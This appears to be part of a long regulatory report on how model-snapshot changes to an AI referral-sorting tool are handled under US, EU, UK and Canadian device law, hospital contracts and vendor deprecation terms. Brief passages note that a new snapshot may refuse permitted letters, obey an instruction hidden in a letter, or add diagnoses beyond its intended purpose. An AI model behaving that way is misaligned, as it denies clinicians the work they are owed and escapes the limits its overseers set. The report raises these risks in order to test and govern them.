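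Even if the provider fully disclosed how it trained the June model, the manufacturer would still need to test it. The manufacturer could not predict from those details how many letters about children the model will missort. The model's performance on those letters is better evidence, and the manufacturer can measure it without the provider's help.

However, a language model has no specification that limits how much a new snapshot can change its behaviour, in the way that a camera's resolution and colour range limit how much a new phone can change the images. The next snapshot may refuse certain letters, follow an instruction hidden in one, or fail on a type of letter that the manufacturer did not think to include in its tests. If a new fault appears in none of the 600 urgent test letters, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 200. At that rate, the fault would affect five urgent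 letters a week across 50 hospitals that each receive 20 a week.

The manufacturer also could not complete some of the protocol, because the provider controls the information it needs. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer identify which parts of the model will change, justify changes to the architecture and keep test data separate from training data. Referral letters are private, so they are unlikely to be in a public training set, but the manufacturer sends its test letters to the provider each time it runs the test. It would need a contractual promise that the provider will not train on them.

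*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review of rules for another technology, states that an authorised plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement". The draft entry is narrower because it keeps the same provider, task and output, but "a later named snapshot" could still mean a model with a different architecture and years of further training. The FDA could reasonably ask for tighter limits, such as excluding new model generations.

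For a tool this narrow, the case for a performance-based plan is stronger than the case against it. The tool produces only two labels, specialists can agree on most of the right answers, and a person can take over when it fails. The case is much weaker for a tool that writes treatment advice, because a reply can be wrong in more ways than a fixed set of thresholds can cover. The reviewer would then rely more on knowledge of the model, which the manufacturer does not have.

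A silent update reaches hospitals before the manufacturer can begin the protocol. The FDA counts it as a deviation even when a manufacturer "cannot" follow its plan, but it has not settled how a plan should handle silent updates. A plan could at least require that every letter go to a booking clerk as soon as testing on the reference set confirms a decline. Someone would still have to reread the routine pile to find letters that the tool had already missorted.

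## Which changes need permission in Europe, the United Kingdom and Canada

The FDA's answer would not cover hospitals in Munich, Leeds or Toronto that also use the referral tool. European, British and Canadian regulators, much like the FDA, consider whether a change could affect safety or performance. But in each place, how closely anyone outside the company examines a new snapshot depends on the tool's risk class, and in some cases no outside review is required.

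### Device law in the European Union

In the EU, a manufacturer hires a notified body to check its device against the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017. National governments designate these organisations, and no central EU agency clears devices. Most devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, do not need a notified body's check. The MDR puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa at least. It goes in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A late cancer diagnosis can kill, so the referral tool might be placed in any of these three classes.

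For a Class III device, the manufacturer needs the notified body's approval before any change that "could affect the safety and performance of the device" or its conditions of use. The notified body decides whether the change needs a full new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. The wording in the FDA's 510(k) rule is "significantly affect", so the European threshold is lower on paper.

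The rule for most Class IIa and IIb devices is vaguer. Here the notified body certifies the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical files of a sample of its devices. The manufacturer must report any plan for "substantial changes" to that system or to the range of devices it covers, but the MDR does not define "substantial". Each notified body sets the details in its own procedures and its contract with the manufacturer, which must cover changes to a device's approved design, intended use and claims, so two companies with similar tools may have to report different things. European guidance for older devices, certified before the MDR applied, treats a changed algorithm as a significant change. A manufacturer that replaced the March model without asking its notified body would take a considerable risk.

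In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a clearer system. The law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *European Commission issues proposal to simplify medical devices regulations* (2025), explains that notified bodies would have to distinguish between changes a manufacturer can make without notice, changes that need notice but not prior approval, and changes that need prior approval. A notified body and a manufacturer could also agree on a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) where appropriate.

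Manufacturers might wait a while for relief even if the proposal becomes law. It changes the requirements for notified bodies, and Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) points out that each body would first have to update its procedures or contracts. The proposal was still before the EU's legislators in March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and the existing rules apply until they adopt it.

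### "Substantial modification" under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second test. It classes an AI device as high-risk if a notified body must assess it, so the referral tool would be high-risk. The Act uses "provider" to mean the company that puts such a system on the market, which here is the device manufacturer, not the model provider.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the system goes on sale that meets two conditions:

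1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change in the original conformity assessment, the check that the product meets the legal requirements.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment.

Suppose the manufacturer never mentioned model changes in its first assessment, and the June model lowers sensitivity from 96% to 94.7%. The high-risk requirements cover accuracy and oblige the manufacturer to state it in the tool's instructions. Those instructions would now be wrong, so the change has arguably affected compliance. If sensitivity rose to 97% instead, the manufacturer could correct the instructions and argue that the tool had met every requirement throughout. Unlike the FDA's rule, the Act's definition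 leaves some room for that argument.

Article 43(4) also contains an exemption for systems that "continue to learn" after they go on sale. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial modifications if the manufacturer determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The referral tool calls a frozen snapshot, so the exemption, read literally, does not cover it.

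A manufacturer may not need the exemption for systems that learn, because a change it planned in the first assessment already falls outside the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act. This reading would make the exemption redundant, though legislators may have included it to remove any doubt about systems whose behaviour changes without a new release. It fits the wording of the definition better than a reading that exempts planned changes only in systems that learn, but a manufacturer would be safer getting the notified body to agree to it in writing.

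It would also have to establish what counts as planned. "We will move to later snapshots" gives notice of a change but does not describe the new model, and the draft plan for the FDA had the same problem. The Act's preamble gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that calls for a new assessment, and a new generation of language model seems at least as large a change.

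None of this binds the referral tool yet. The high-risk duties were due to reach medical devices on 2 August 2027, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. This amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to a trade association's notice, Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*. A tool already on sale when the duties begin comes under them once its design changes significantly, so a new snapshot in September 2028 might bring an old tool under the high-risk rules.

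In December 2025 the Commission proposed going further than a delay by moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of its requirements would not have applied to them directly. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, reports that the Council and Parliament decided against this on 7 May 2026, so devices remain fully within the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a mechanism that could still reduce the overlap by limiting AI Act duties where the law for a particular sector already has similar requirements. If the Commission uses it for changes to devices, manufacturers may eventually face one test instead of two.

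### British rules, current and proposed

Northern Ireland follows the current EU device regulations. Great Britain still uses rules based on the EU directives that the MDR replaced, where approved bodies do the work of notified bodies. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees the system.

The manufacturer must notify its approved body of a significant or substantial change, or have the device reassessed. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes how poorly this works for AI. The principle is in the annexes of the old directives, and the main guidance on it is also old. Many manufacturers look at newer EU guidance that was not written for the British rules, while approved bodies are still working out how to apply those rules to AI, so companies ask case by case. The law firm Baker McKenzie had already asked in *AI as a medical device*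 (2023) how the maker of a continuously trained model could ever be certain that a change was not "substantial".

The referral tool may not have to meet even that uncertain test. Under the British rules, much diagnostic software reaches Class IIa only if it allows "direct diagnosis". A tool that marks letters as urgent or routine arguably does not, which would put it in Class I, where manufacturers certify their own devices. The manufacturer could then change models without asking an approved body, although the same tool would need a notified body in Northern Ireland. The MHRA found persistent uncertainty about what direct diagnosis means when the output is ordinary language. A note that a patient "appears to have iron deficiency anaemia" looks more like a diagnosis than a low haemoglobin reading does, but both may lead a doctor to take the same action.

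The MHRA plans to bring PCCPs into law through the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations, which it announced and opened for comment on 8 May 2026 (MHRA, 2026). An approved body would have to approve each plan, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. Medilink South West, a regional industry group, says in its guide *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026* that the manufacturer would also need a robust quality system, risk management and data from the device in use. The draft has no force until ministers make it law. Its PCCP provisions exclude Class I devices, so if the referral tool stayed in Class I, its maker would have no plan to follow and no one to approve one.

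Wider reform is also under way. On 6 October 2026, the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of an independent commission on AI in healthcare (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

### What the Airlock found when models changed

The AI Airlock is an MHRA programme that tests regulation on real products with their developers. Seven products took part in its second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026. Safe Summarisation, a language-model tool from NHS England for discharge summaries, was the most similar to the referral tool.

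NHS England's team wrote a trial PCCP that covered changes to the foundation model, the prompts, the reference data and the monitoring settings. Each kind of change had its own trigger, evidence requirements and human sign-off. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) gives a move from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4.6 as an example of what a plan might allow. The team used the same measures for everyday monitoring and for judging a new model, including how often the model made things up and how much of the record it covered. If a new model missed a threshold, the change stopped. The team also confirmed that using another language model as the judge was not enough by itself.

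The trial suggests that swapping a foundation model can be a major or a minor change, depending on whether the new model belongs to the same family and reasons in the same way. That is a sensible starting point, but a shared family name is weak evidence of similar behaviour. GPT-4's March and June 2023 snapshots behaved quite differently despite belonging to the same family. If minor changes needed only a smaller test, a manufacturer could easily miss that a new model had become much worse on letters about children.

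NHS England ran the trial with synthetic data in a test environment. The trial is therefore evidence that a developer can write and follow such a plan for a language model, but much weaker evidence that the plan would stop a harmful model from reaching patients.

TORTUS, another product in the programme, drafts notes from recorded consultations. It produced possible out-of-scope content in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails, and in 20% with them. The tool could therefore exceed its intended purpose without a model update. A new snapshot could raise or lower that rate, so a test before a switch should measure it too.

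TORTUS also had a guardrail against malicious instructions that worked well in simulated testing but made no significant difference in live use, because real users were not trying to manipulate the tool. A manufacturer that tests a new snapshot mainly on artificial attacks may learn little about how it will perform in routine use.

PANProfiler, which analyses images of bowel cancer tissue, moved from version 1.0 to 1.1 during the programme. The update improved performance without changing the intended purpose, clinical claim or risk class, but current guidance did not make clear whether such an improvement was a significant change. The MHRA is concerned that manufacturers may either file full resubmissions for small improvements or let a clinically important change through with too little scrutiny.

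The risk to patients can also rise while the model stays the same. The makers of DeepX AI, a tool that helps triage skin lesions, explored whether a plan could gradually reduce how often clinicians confirm its results. The MHRA concluded that the type of technical change is not enough to determine whether a change is significant. Replacing the referral tool's model, for example, might be a modest change at a hospital where a nurse rereads every routine letter, but a serious one at a hospital that has stopped this check. As workshop participants noted, such checks can slacken, so the safeguard cited in the original assessment may have weakened by the time a new model arrives.

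The MHRA also wants thresholds that reflect clinical importance, and participants proposed combining the frequency of errors with their severity. Suppose two snapshots each miss 24 of 600 urgent letters, but one misses letters about suspected cancer and the other misses letters about painful knees. The first is less safe, but a plan that counts only missed letters would give both the same result.

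### Canada's 2025 guidance

Health Canada, the national regulator, licenses devices in Classes II to IV. The manufacturer of a Class III or IV device must apply to amend its licence before making a significant change, which the regulations define as one that could reasonably be expected to affect safety or effectiveness. A software change can be significant in this sense. The manufacturer of a Class II device needs an amendment if it changes the medical conditions or purposes the device is for, or a few other details such as its name or class, but not if only the device's performance changes. The referral tool might well be in Class II, since a wrongly sorted letter rarely puts anyone in immediate danger. If so, its maker could replace the model without applying, as long as the tool remained safe and effective and the maker had evidence of that.

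Health Canada published its guidance on machine-learning devices on 5 February 2025. Smart & Biggar's *Medical devices updates* notes that it covers new and amendment applications for all three licensed classes. Fasken's *Pre-market considerations for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025) says manufacturers should describe how they have applied the ten principles of good machine learning practice throughout the product's life. The guidance also gives PCCPs an important role, and Lamoureux, Health Canada's head of digital health, told RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, that the agency was accepting them. Lamoureux added that the agency now attaches conditions to some licences for higher-risk devices, requiring monitoring after sale to check that the manufacturer's data apply to the wider Canadian population.

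In an earlier draft, Health Canada (2023) described the purpose of a PCCP more narrowly than the FDA does, as a way to authorise planned changes in advance where this is "needed to address a known risk". The retirement of a hosted snapshot fits that description quite well, because the manufacturer knows when it applies for a licence that the March model will eventually disappear and that an untested replacement could miss urgent letters. Switching only because the June model is cheaper would be harder to justify in those terms.

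### The five joint principles

Canadian, British and American regulators had already agreed on what a good plan looks like. In October 2023 they jointly published five principles, in MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023) and matching documents from the other two agencies. A plan should be:

1. **Focused and bounded.** It describes specific changes and keeps the device within its original intended use.
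2. **Risk-based.** The manufacturer manages the risk of each change, and of all the changes together.
3. **Evidence-based.** Data gathered throughout the device's life show that the benefits still outweigh the risks, using methods that make clinical sense.
4. **Transparent.** Users and others affected get clear information about the planned changes and about how the device performs.
5. **Written from a total product lifecycle perspective.** The plan works alongside the manufacturer's existing quality, risk and monitoring systems for as long as the device is in use.

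The principles are not binding, and the regulators wrote them two years before the FDA cleared UpDoc. The first principle is the hardest to apply to a hosted model, because the provider decides what the next snapshot will be. The EU was not a party to them, but a plan that met them would be a reasonable starting point for discussions with a notified body.

### Replacing the March model

The table follows one event, in which the manufacturer deliberately replaces the March snapshot with the June one and keeps the same intended purpose.

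| Rules | Who must act | When | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 510(k) device | Manufacturer applies to the FDA | Before, unless an authorised plan covers it | Tests of the changed tool against a device already legally on sale |
| EU device law | Manufacturer tells its notified body, which assesses the change | Before, if the MDR or their contract requires it | Revised technical file, with new tests and risk assessment |
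| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Manufacturer and notified body | Before, if the change is a substantial modification | Proof that the tool still meets the high-risk requirements |
| Great Britain now, Class IIa or above | Manufacturer tells its approved body | Before, if the change is significant | Settled case by case |
| Great Britain under the draft rules, Class IIa or above | Manufacturer follows a plan that its approved body has approved | Plan approved first; no full recertification for each change | Results that meet the plan's criteria, and data from use |
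| Great Britain now, Class I | Manufacturer alone | Its own checks come before release | Its own technical file |
| Canada, Class III or IV | Manufacturer applies to Health Canada | Before, unless an authorised plan covers it | Evidence that the changed tool is safe and effective |
| Canada, Class II | Manufacturer alone | Its own checks come before release | Its own records |

A company that sells the tool everywhere will probably run one large test and use the results in every application, but the approvals will arrive on different dates. For some months, hospitals in Toronto might have the June model while those in Munich still use the March one, and the company would have to maintain two prompts, two reference sets and two sets of instructions. It might prefer to keep every hospital on the March model until the slowest regulator has finished, even if the June model misses fewer urgent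 letters.

Like the FDA's rule, the other rules are written for manufacturers that know about the change. The MDR refers to changes that a manufacturer "plans to introduce", and Canada's regulations to changes that it "proposes to make". If the provider alters the model without telling the manufacturer, the manufacturer has no plan to report, and its first legal duty may arise only when something goes wrong. Under the MDR, it must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. Great Britain strengthened its monitoring rules in 2024, but the MHRA acknowledges that they were designed on the assumption that changes in performance are discrete and detectable. Participants in the Airlock told the MHRA that third-party foundation models can change a device's behaviour in ways that are hard to link to a particular event.

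Providers also set the dates of announced retirements without regard to how long a notified body takes. If the March model goes offline before the notified body has approved the June one, the manufacturer must either switch the tool off or run an unapproved model.

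## Clinical uses that device law does not cover

If a clinical tool is not a medical device, its maker can switch to a newer model without asking a device regulator. Most language models in American healthcare seem to be used in tools of this kind. After the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. UpDoc, which the FDA had already cleared, looks like an exception, but there are probably few others.

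### Where device law stops

**Note-writing assistants** usually fall outside device law in the United States, because the FDA accepts that software can summarise a patient's record for a clinician without being a device. The same assistant could be a device in England. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, software that only transcribes speech is probably not a device, but software that uses generative AI to summarise the transcript probably is. The practical difference may be small, since NHS England's register of suppliers requires only a self-certified Class I registration.

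**Administrative tools** handle bookings, billing and insurance, but they can affect care. In a Medicare pilot called WISeR, AI helps decide in advance whether the government insurer will pay for a treatment. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinician review. If a model update lowered the AI's approval rate to 50%, more patients would wait for a reviewer, but no device rule would apply.

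**General chatbots** fall outside device law because the law depends on what a product's maker intends it for, and chatbot makers generally do not offer them as medical devices. A doctor who asks one about a drug interaction is using an ordinary consumer or office product.

**Decision support** is the hardest group to place. Congress excluded some of it from device law in the 21st Century Cures Act, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads the exclusion. A software function is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

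1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

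The FDA holds that software fails the third criterion if it gives one specific answer or instruction instead of options. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. The FDA could withdraw this policy without a change in the law. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning.

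### Two variants of the referral tool

In the first variant, the tool marks each letter "urgent" or "routine" and a booking clerk acts on the mark. This tool is probably a device, because the clerk is not a health professional and the one-word label comes with no explanation. The FDA's closest example is software that uses a radiologist's findings and other admission information to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre. The agency calls that software a device because its output is specific and time-critical. The comparison is imperfect because a decision about a suspected cancer can take days, rather than the minutes available for a stroke.

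In the second variant, a consultant opens every letter and sees it beside the matching passages from the hospital's referral criteria. The tool suggests a clinic, and the consultant decides. In a similar FDA example, software recommends a single pathway for a patient with chronic low back pain, such as referral to a spinal surgeon, and a professional reviews the recommendation. The FDA would not enforce the device rules against that software, but it would if the software handled acute back pain after an injury. The second variant might therefore go unregulated for letters to the chronic pain clinic but be regulated as a device for letters about sudden chest pain, even though the same model handles both.

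A new snapshot could change the answers of both variants equally. The consultant's review is a reason to regulate the second variant less, because a person has a better chance of catching a mistake, but the consultant should still be told that the model has changed. Automation bias may also have weakened that review by the time the June model arrives.

The fourth criterion gives the maker an indirect reason to keep its information current. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe how the developer built and validated the algorithm, on what data and with what results. In one example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because its labelling omits such details. If the referral tool's maker switches to the June model but leaves the March results in the labelling, the labelling describes a different model from the one the consultant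 is using, and the tool arguably no longer meets the criterion. But the maker decides for itself whether the tool meets the criterion and files nothing, so the FDA would probably find out only if somebody complained.

### A federal label that ends on 28 December 2026

Some of these tools also come under a transparency rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies electronic health record software. Since January 2025, the rule (ONC, 2024) has required developers of certified software to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive decision support tool they supply. According to Nonalgorithmic, these include the tool's purpose, known risks, training data, performance and planned maintenance.

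The 2024 rule also requires developers to review this information on an ongoing basis and update it as necessary, but it does not require them to announce changes. A developer could replace the model and edit the label, and the hospital would learn of the change only if somebody checked the label again. The rule also applies only to tools "supplied as part of certified health IT" (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026), so a referral tool that the hospital bought separately might have no label.

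In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the requirement, along with 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria, but it still ends the source-attribute requirement and the accompanying duty to manage the tools' risks. Both lapse on 28 December.

ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Clinicians probably did rarely open the labels, but most of the public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the labels' main readers are the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. The argument about the FDA and the discrimination rule is unconvincing for tools that the FDA leaves alone. The discrimination rule might help if an update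 made the referral tool worse for one ethnic group, but not if it made the tool equally worse for everybody.

### What hospitals' own guidance says about updates

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops standards for medical AI, published joint guidance on using AI responsibly. According to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the guidance covers drift that occurs when data or algorithms are altered, workflows change, or "vendor updates roll out". It also advises hospitals to "establish lines of communication with vendor companies for any relevant performance updates", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*.

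A hospital could set up such a line and hear nothing, because the guidance places no duty on the vendor. HIT Consultant (2025) reports that hospitals can also interpret the guidance's policies on local validation and monitoring flexibly, and that the Joint Commission plans a voluntary certification based on later, more detailed playbooks. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, lists vendors' model cards among the things to request, but after 28 December American vendors will no longer have to produce them for certified software.

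NHS England is more specific about contracts for note-writing assistants. It says these contracts should "define terms for ongoing maintenance, including software updates, bug fixes, and enhancements". It also says hospitals should plan to retrain staff after updates, and should collect and analyse their own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's. But it does not set a notice period for a new model or ask suppliers to say which model they use.

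English hospitals have one safeguard that does not depend on whether a product is legally a medical device. National clinical safety standards apply to all digital products in the NHS. One standard requires the supplier to complete a safety case, and another requires the hospital to complete its own, with a hazard log. A hospital could list in that log the risk that the supplier changes the model without telling it. The hospital would then have to name a way to control that hazard, and the contract is the obvious place to start.

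### What a hospital can ask for in its contract

Hall Render advises companies that depend on outside foundation models to look for controls on versions, update notifications, audit rights and plans for failure. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and require them again with every model update. The terms for the referral tool might look like this, with illustrative periods:

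| Term | What the hospital asks of the tool's maker | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Named version | The contract names the snapshot and cloud platform, and the log records both for every letter | The provider can still change its filters and serving software |
| Notice | 30 days' written notice of a new snapshot or prompt, and notice within one day of any change the maker discovers late | The maker cannot pass on a warning it never received |
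| Evidence | Old and new test results, separately for each patient group | The maker's test letters may not resemble this hospital's |
| Test access | Two weeks in which both versions read the hospital's letters but staff see only the old version's marks | The hospital or the maker pays for every letter twice |
| Rollback | A return to the old snapshot within a day of the hospital's request | It ends when the provider retires that snapshot |
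| Exit | The right to leave without penalty if the new version does worse | Staff sort letters by hand until a replacement arrives |

Test access is probably the most valuable of these to a small hospital, because it greatly reduces the work of checking. If 200 letters arrive each week, both versions will label 400 in a fortnight. If they label 32 differently, one version must be right and the other wrong on each of those letters, because there are only two labels. A consultant can read just the 32 and count how many each version got right. At two minutes per letter, this takes about an hour, while sorting all 400 would take more than 13 hours. The comparison shows which version is better, but not how good either is, because both may have missed the same urgent letter.

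The tool's maker can only promise a hospital what it can obtain from the model provider. If the provider gives the maker two weeks' notice of a change, the maker cannot reliably give the hospital thirty days' notice, so a careful hospital would ask to see the provider's terms before signing. Quality rules require device manufacturers to control their suppliers, but the maker of an unregulated tool has no such duty unless a customer demands it.

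Local testing is better documented than contract terms. The earlier surveys found that about six in ten US hospitals that use predictive models test them locally, but a hospital can do this without having any right to be told about new versions. Epstein observes that medical practices rarely know which model their products use. This suggests that many contracts do not name the model, though it is one doctor's experience. A large hospital group can refuse to sign a contract without these terms, but a rural clinic will usually have to accept the maker's standard contract.

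### When a summariser starts to diagnose

Suppose a hospital uses a note-writing assistant that its maker sells only for summarising consultations. The provider then redirects the model alias to a new model, which ends some notes with a likely diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned.

In the United States, this would not automatically make the assistant a regulated device. The FDA's guidance allows software to offer a clinician possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, and sometimes a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable. But the assistant would probably fail the fourth criterion, because its maker has never validated its diagnoses and so has no evidence to show the doctor. The assistant would also count as a regulated device if it warned of sepsis, which is time-critical, or if patients received the summaries as advice.

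For the first few days, the maker could fairly argue that all four criteria concern what the software is intended for, and that it never intended any diagnoses. That defence becomes much weaker once the maker knows about the diagnoses and leaves them in, and it fails if the maker starts to advertise them. Hall Render advises companies to consider a tool's realistic outputs as well as their own claims about it. It also reports the FDA's tentative view that an instruction may still count as one even if users are told to talk to their doctor.

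An update can also bring a tool under device law by changing what it reads. If the second variant of the referral tool switches from a text-only model to one that accepts images, and its software forwards whole letters, the model may begin to assess a photograph of a mole that a family doctor enclosed. A tool that analyses a medical image fails the first criterion, even if the consultant reviews the result carefully.

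In England the summariser is probably already a medical device, so the update would take it beyond its intended purpose and might move it into a higher risk class. NHS England warns that generative models may add such functions "unintentionally, or without prompt", and recommends restrictive output formats to limit them. A note template with no diagnosis field would help, though the model could still put a diagnosis in the free text.

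The doctor who signs the notes would probably notice the change first. If the old model added a diagnosis to 2% of notes and the new one adds it to 10%, a doctor who signs 15 notes a day would go from seeing it once every three or four days to once or twice a day. But the doctor may find the added diagnoses useful and have no reason to report them. The maker might miss them if it checks notes only for omissions and invented facts, and no regulator in the United States would be checking for them.

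A hospital could detect the change with a monthly audit, in which someone compares 100 notes with their transcripts and raises the alarm if seven or more contain an added diagnosis. If 2% of all notes had an added diagnosis, about 0.4% of audits would lead to a false alarm. If the rate rose to 10%, an audit would catch the change about 88% of the time. The audit is possible only if the transcripts still exist. NHS England tells hospitals to ask suppliers how long they keep transcripts before buying.

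## How vendors announce updates and retire models

How much notice the referral tool's maker can promise hospitals depends on the terms of the company that serves the model. Deprecation is the announcement that a version will be withdrawn, and retirement is the day it stops working. OpenAI calls retirement a shutdown, and Amazon calls it end of life.

### What five companies promise

The table compares the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for renting AI models. The terms come mainly from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, AWS's *Model lifecycle* and the other companies' equivalents, as they stood on the dates shown. The Google and Microsoft terms are from May 2026 and may have changed since.

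| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms as of | 18 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 18 May 2026 | 14 November 2026 |
| Snapshots | Yes | Yes | "Stable" versions | Dated versions | The provider's versions |
| Minimum notice of retirement | Six months; three for specialised models | 60 days | None stated | 60 days | Six months or 45 days, depending on the model |
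| Availability from launch | No minimum stated | Tentatively, at least a year | A "not before" date for some models | 18 months; 12 for some models | A date on each model's information page |
| Automatic upgrades | Through aliases only | Through aliases only | Through aliases only | Optional on standard deployments | None |
| Access after retirement | Sometimes, on dedicated capacity | None offered | None offered | None; no extensions | Only by private arrangement with the provider |
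| Changes under the same name | Announces some in its changelog | Fixes weights and configuration, but not filters or routing | Stable models "usually don't change" | Fixes weights; says security patches don't affect outputs | Not covered in its lifecycle terms |

OpenAI gives much longer notice than Anthropic, six months compared with 60 days, but a manufacturer also needs to know how long a model will last. When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a date, usually a year away, before which it does not expect to retire the model. It may keep the model for longer. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was still active on 3 December 2026, seven weeks after its earliest retirement date. Microsoft sets the actual retirement date at launch, so its 60-day email reminds customers of a date they could already look up.

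A vendor's email notice may not reach the right person. Microsoft emails the owner of the Azure subscription. Anthropic emails customers of its own service, but tells those who use a cloud platform to check retirement dates themselves. A manufacturer can have its software check a model's status every morning, since OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS all make this information available to programs. However, Microsoft uses "Deprecated" in its documentation for a model that still works and in its programming interface for one that has already stopped, so software that waits for that status will raise the alarm too late.

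None of these lifecycle terms sets a different notice period for healthcare, so the referral tool gets the same notice as a consumer app. Microsoft advises customers with high-risk or regulated uses to upgrade manually and certify the new version first, but gives them no extra time to do so. Its separate cloud for government customers usually offers only one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives. A government-run hospital on that cloud could therefore have less time to upgrade than a private hospital. A large health system may be able to negotiate better terms privately.

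### Dates that moved

On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027. That is 92 days' notice, about half the six months OpenAI promises in its terms for generally available models. The terms allow a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no such reason in the retirement notice. In June it had given users of GPT-5 and o3 the full six months.

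Amazon's promises also have exceptions. For models launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least six months between the announcement and the end of life, but its schedule shows much shorter periods in some regions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 34 days in London, from 10 October to 13 November 2026, and Claude 3 Haiku had 31 days in Zurich and São Paulo. If a hospital in Leeds required its letters to stay in the UK, the tool's maker could not send them to a region where the model lasted longer.

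Vendors can also postpone a retirement. On 14 September 2026, Google Cloud moved the retirement of an image model from 2 October to March 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The change came 18 days before the original date, when some customers may already have rushed to replace the model. Shutdown dates can also differ between Google's two services for developers. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user asked why one service listed no date for the model while the other listed 20 October 2026.

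The recommended replacement can change while a manufacturer is testing it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for the first GPT-5 snapshot. By 18 November, less than four weeks before the snapshot's retirement, it listed GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A manufacturer halfway through testing GPT-5.6 Sol would do better to finish than to start again with GPT-6.1 Sol, though it would probably have to replace GPT-5.6 Sol sooner.

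### The same model on another platform

A manufacturer can sometimes keep using a model for longer by switching platforms. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own service on 30 November 2026, but Amazon plans to keep it on Bedrock until 8 April 2027, 129 days later. Cloud platforms can also retire a model earlier than its developer does. Microsoft retired the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o from standard Azure deployments on 31 March 2026, more than nine months before OpenAI's own retirement date.

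The manufacturer has to set up its second platform early. Bedrock closes a model to new customers once it announces the model's end of life, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use the model for 15 days. Running the reference set there every week would keep access open. Azure closes a model to new customers a year after launch and applies this rule to each subscription separately. If the maker of the referral tool opens a new subscription for every hospital, a hospital that joins in month 13 can't use the same model as the others.

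Some older models cost more on Bedrock in their last months. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a software developer's blog post, gives the extended-access price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. If each letter and its prompt came to 2,000 input tokens, the hospital's 200 letters a week would cost about $2.40 a week before output charges, so the hospital could easily afford three more months.

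### Automatic upgrades

Azure customers can set a standard deployment to upgrade as soon as Microsoft makes a new model version the default, to upgrade only when the current version retires, or never to upgrade. A deployment set never to upgrade stops working when its version retires. Deployments on reserved capacity never upgrade automatically.

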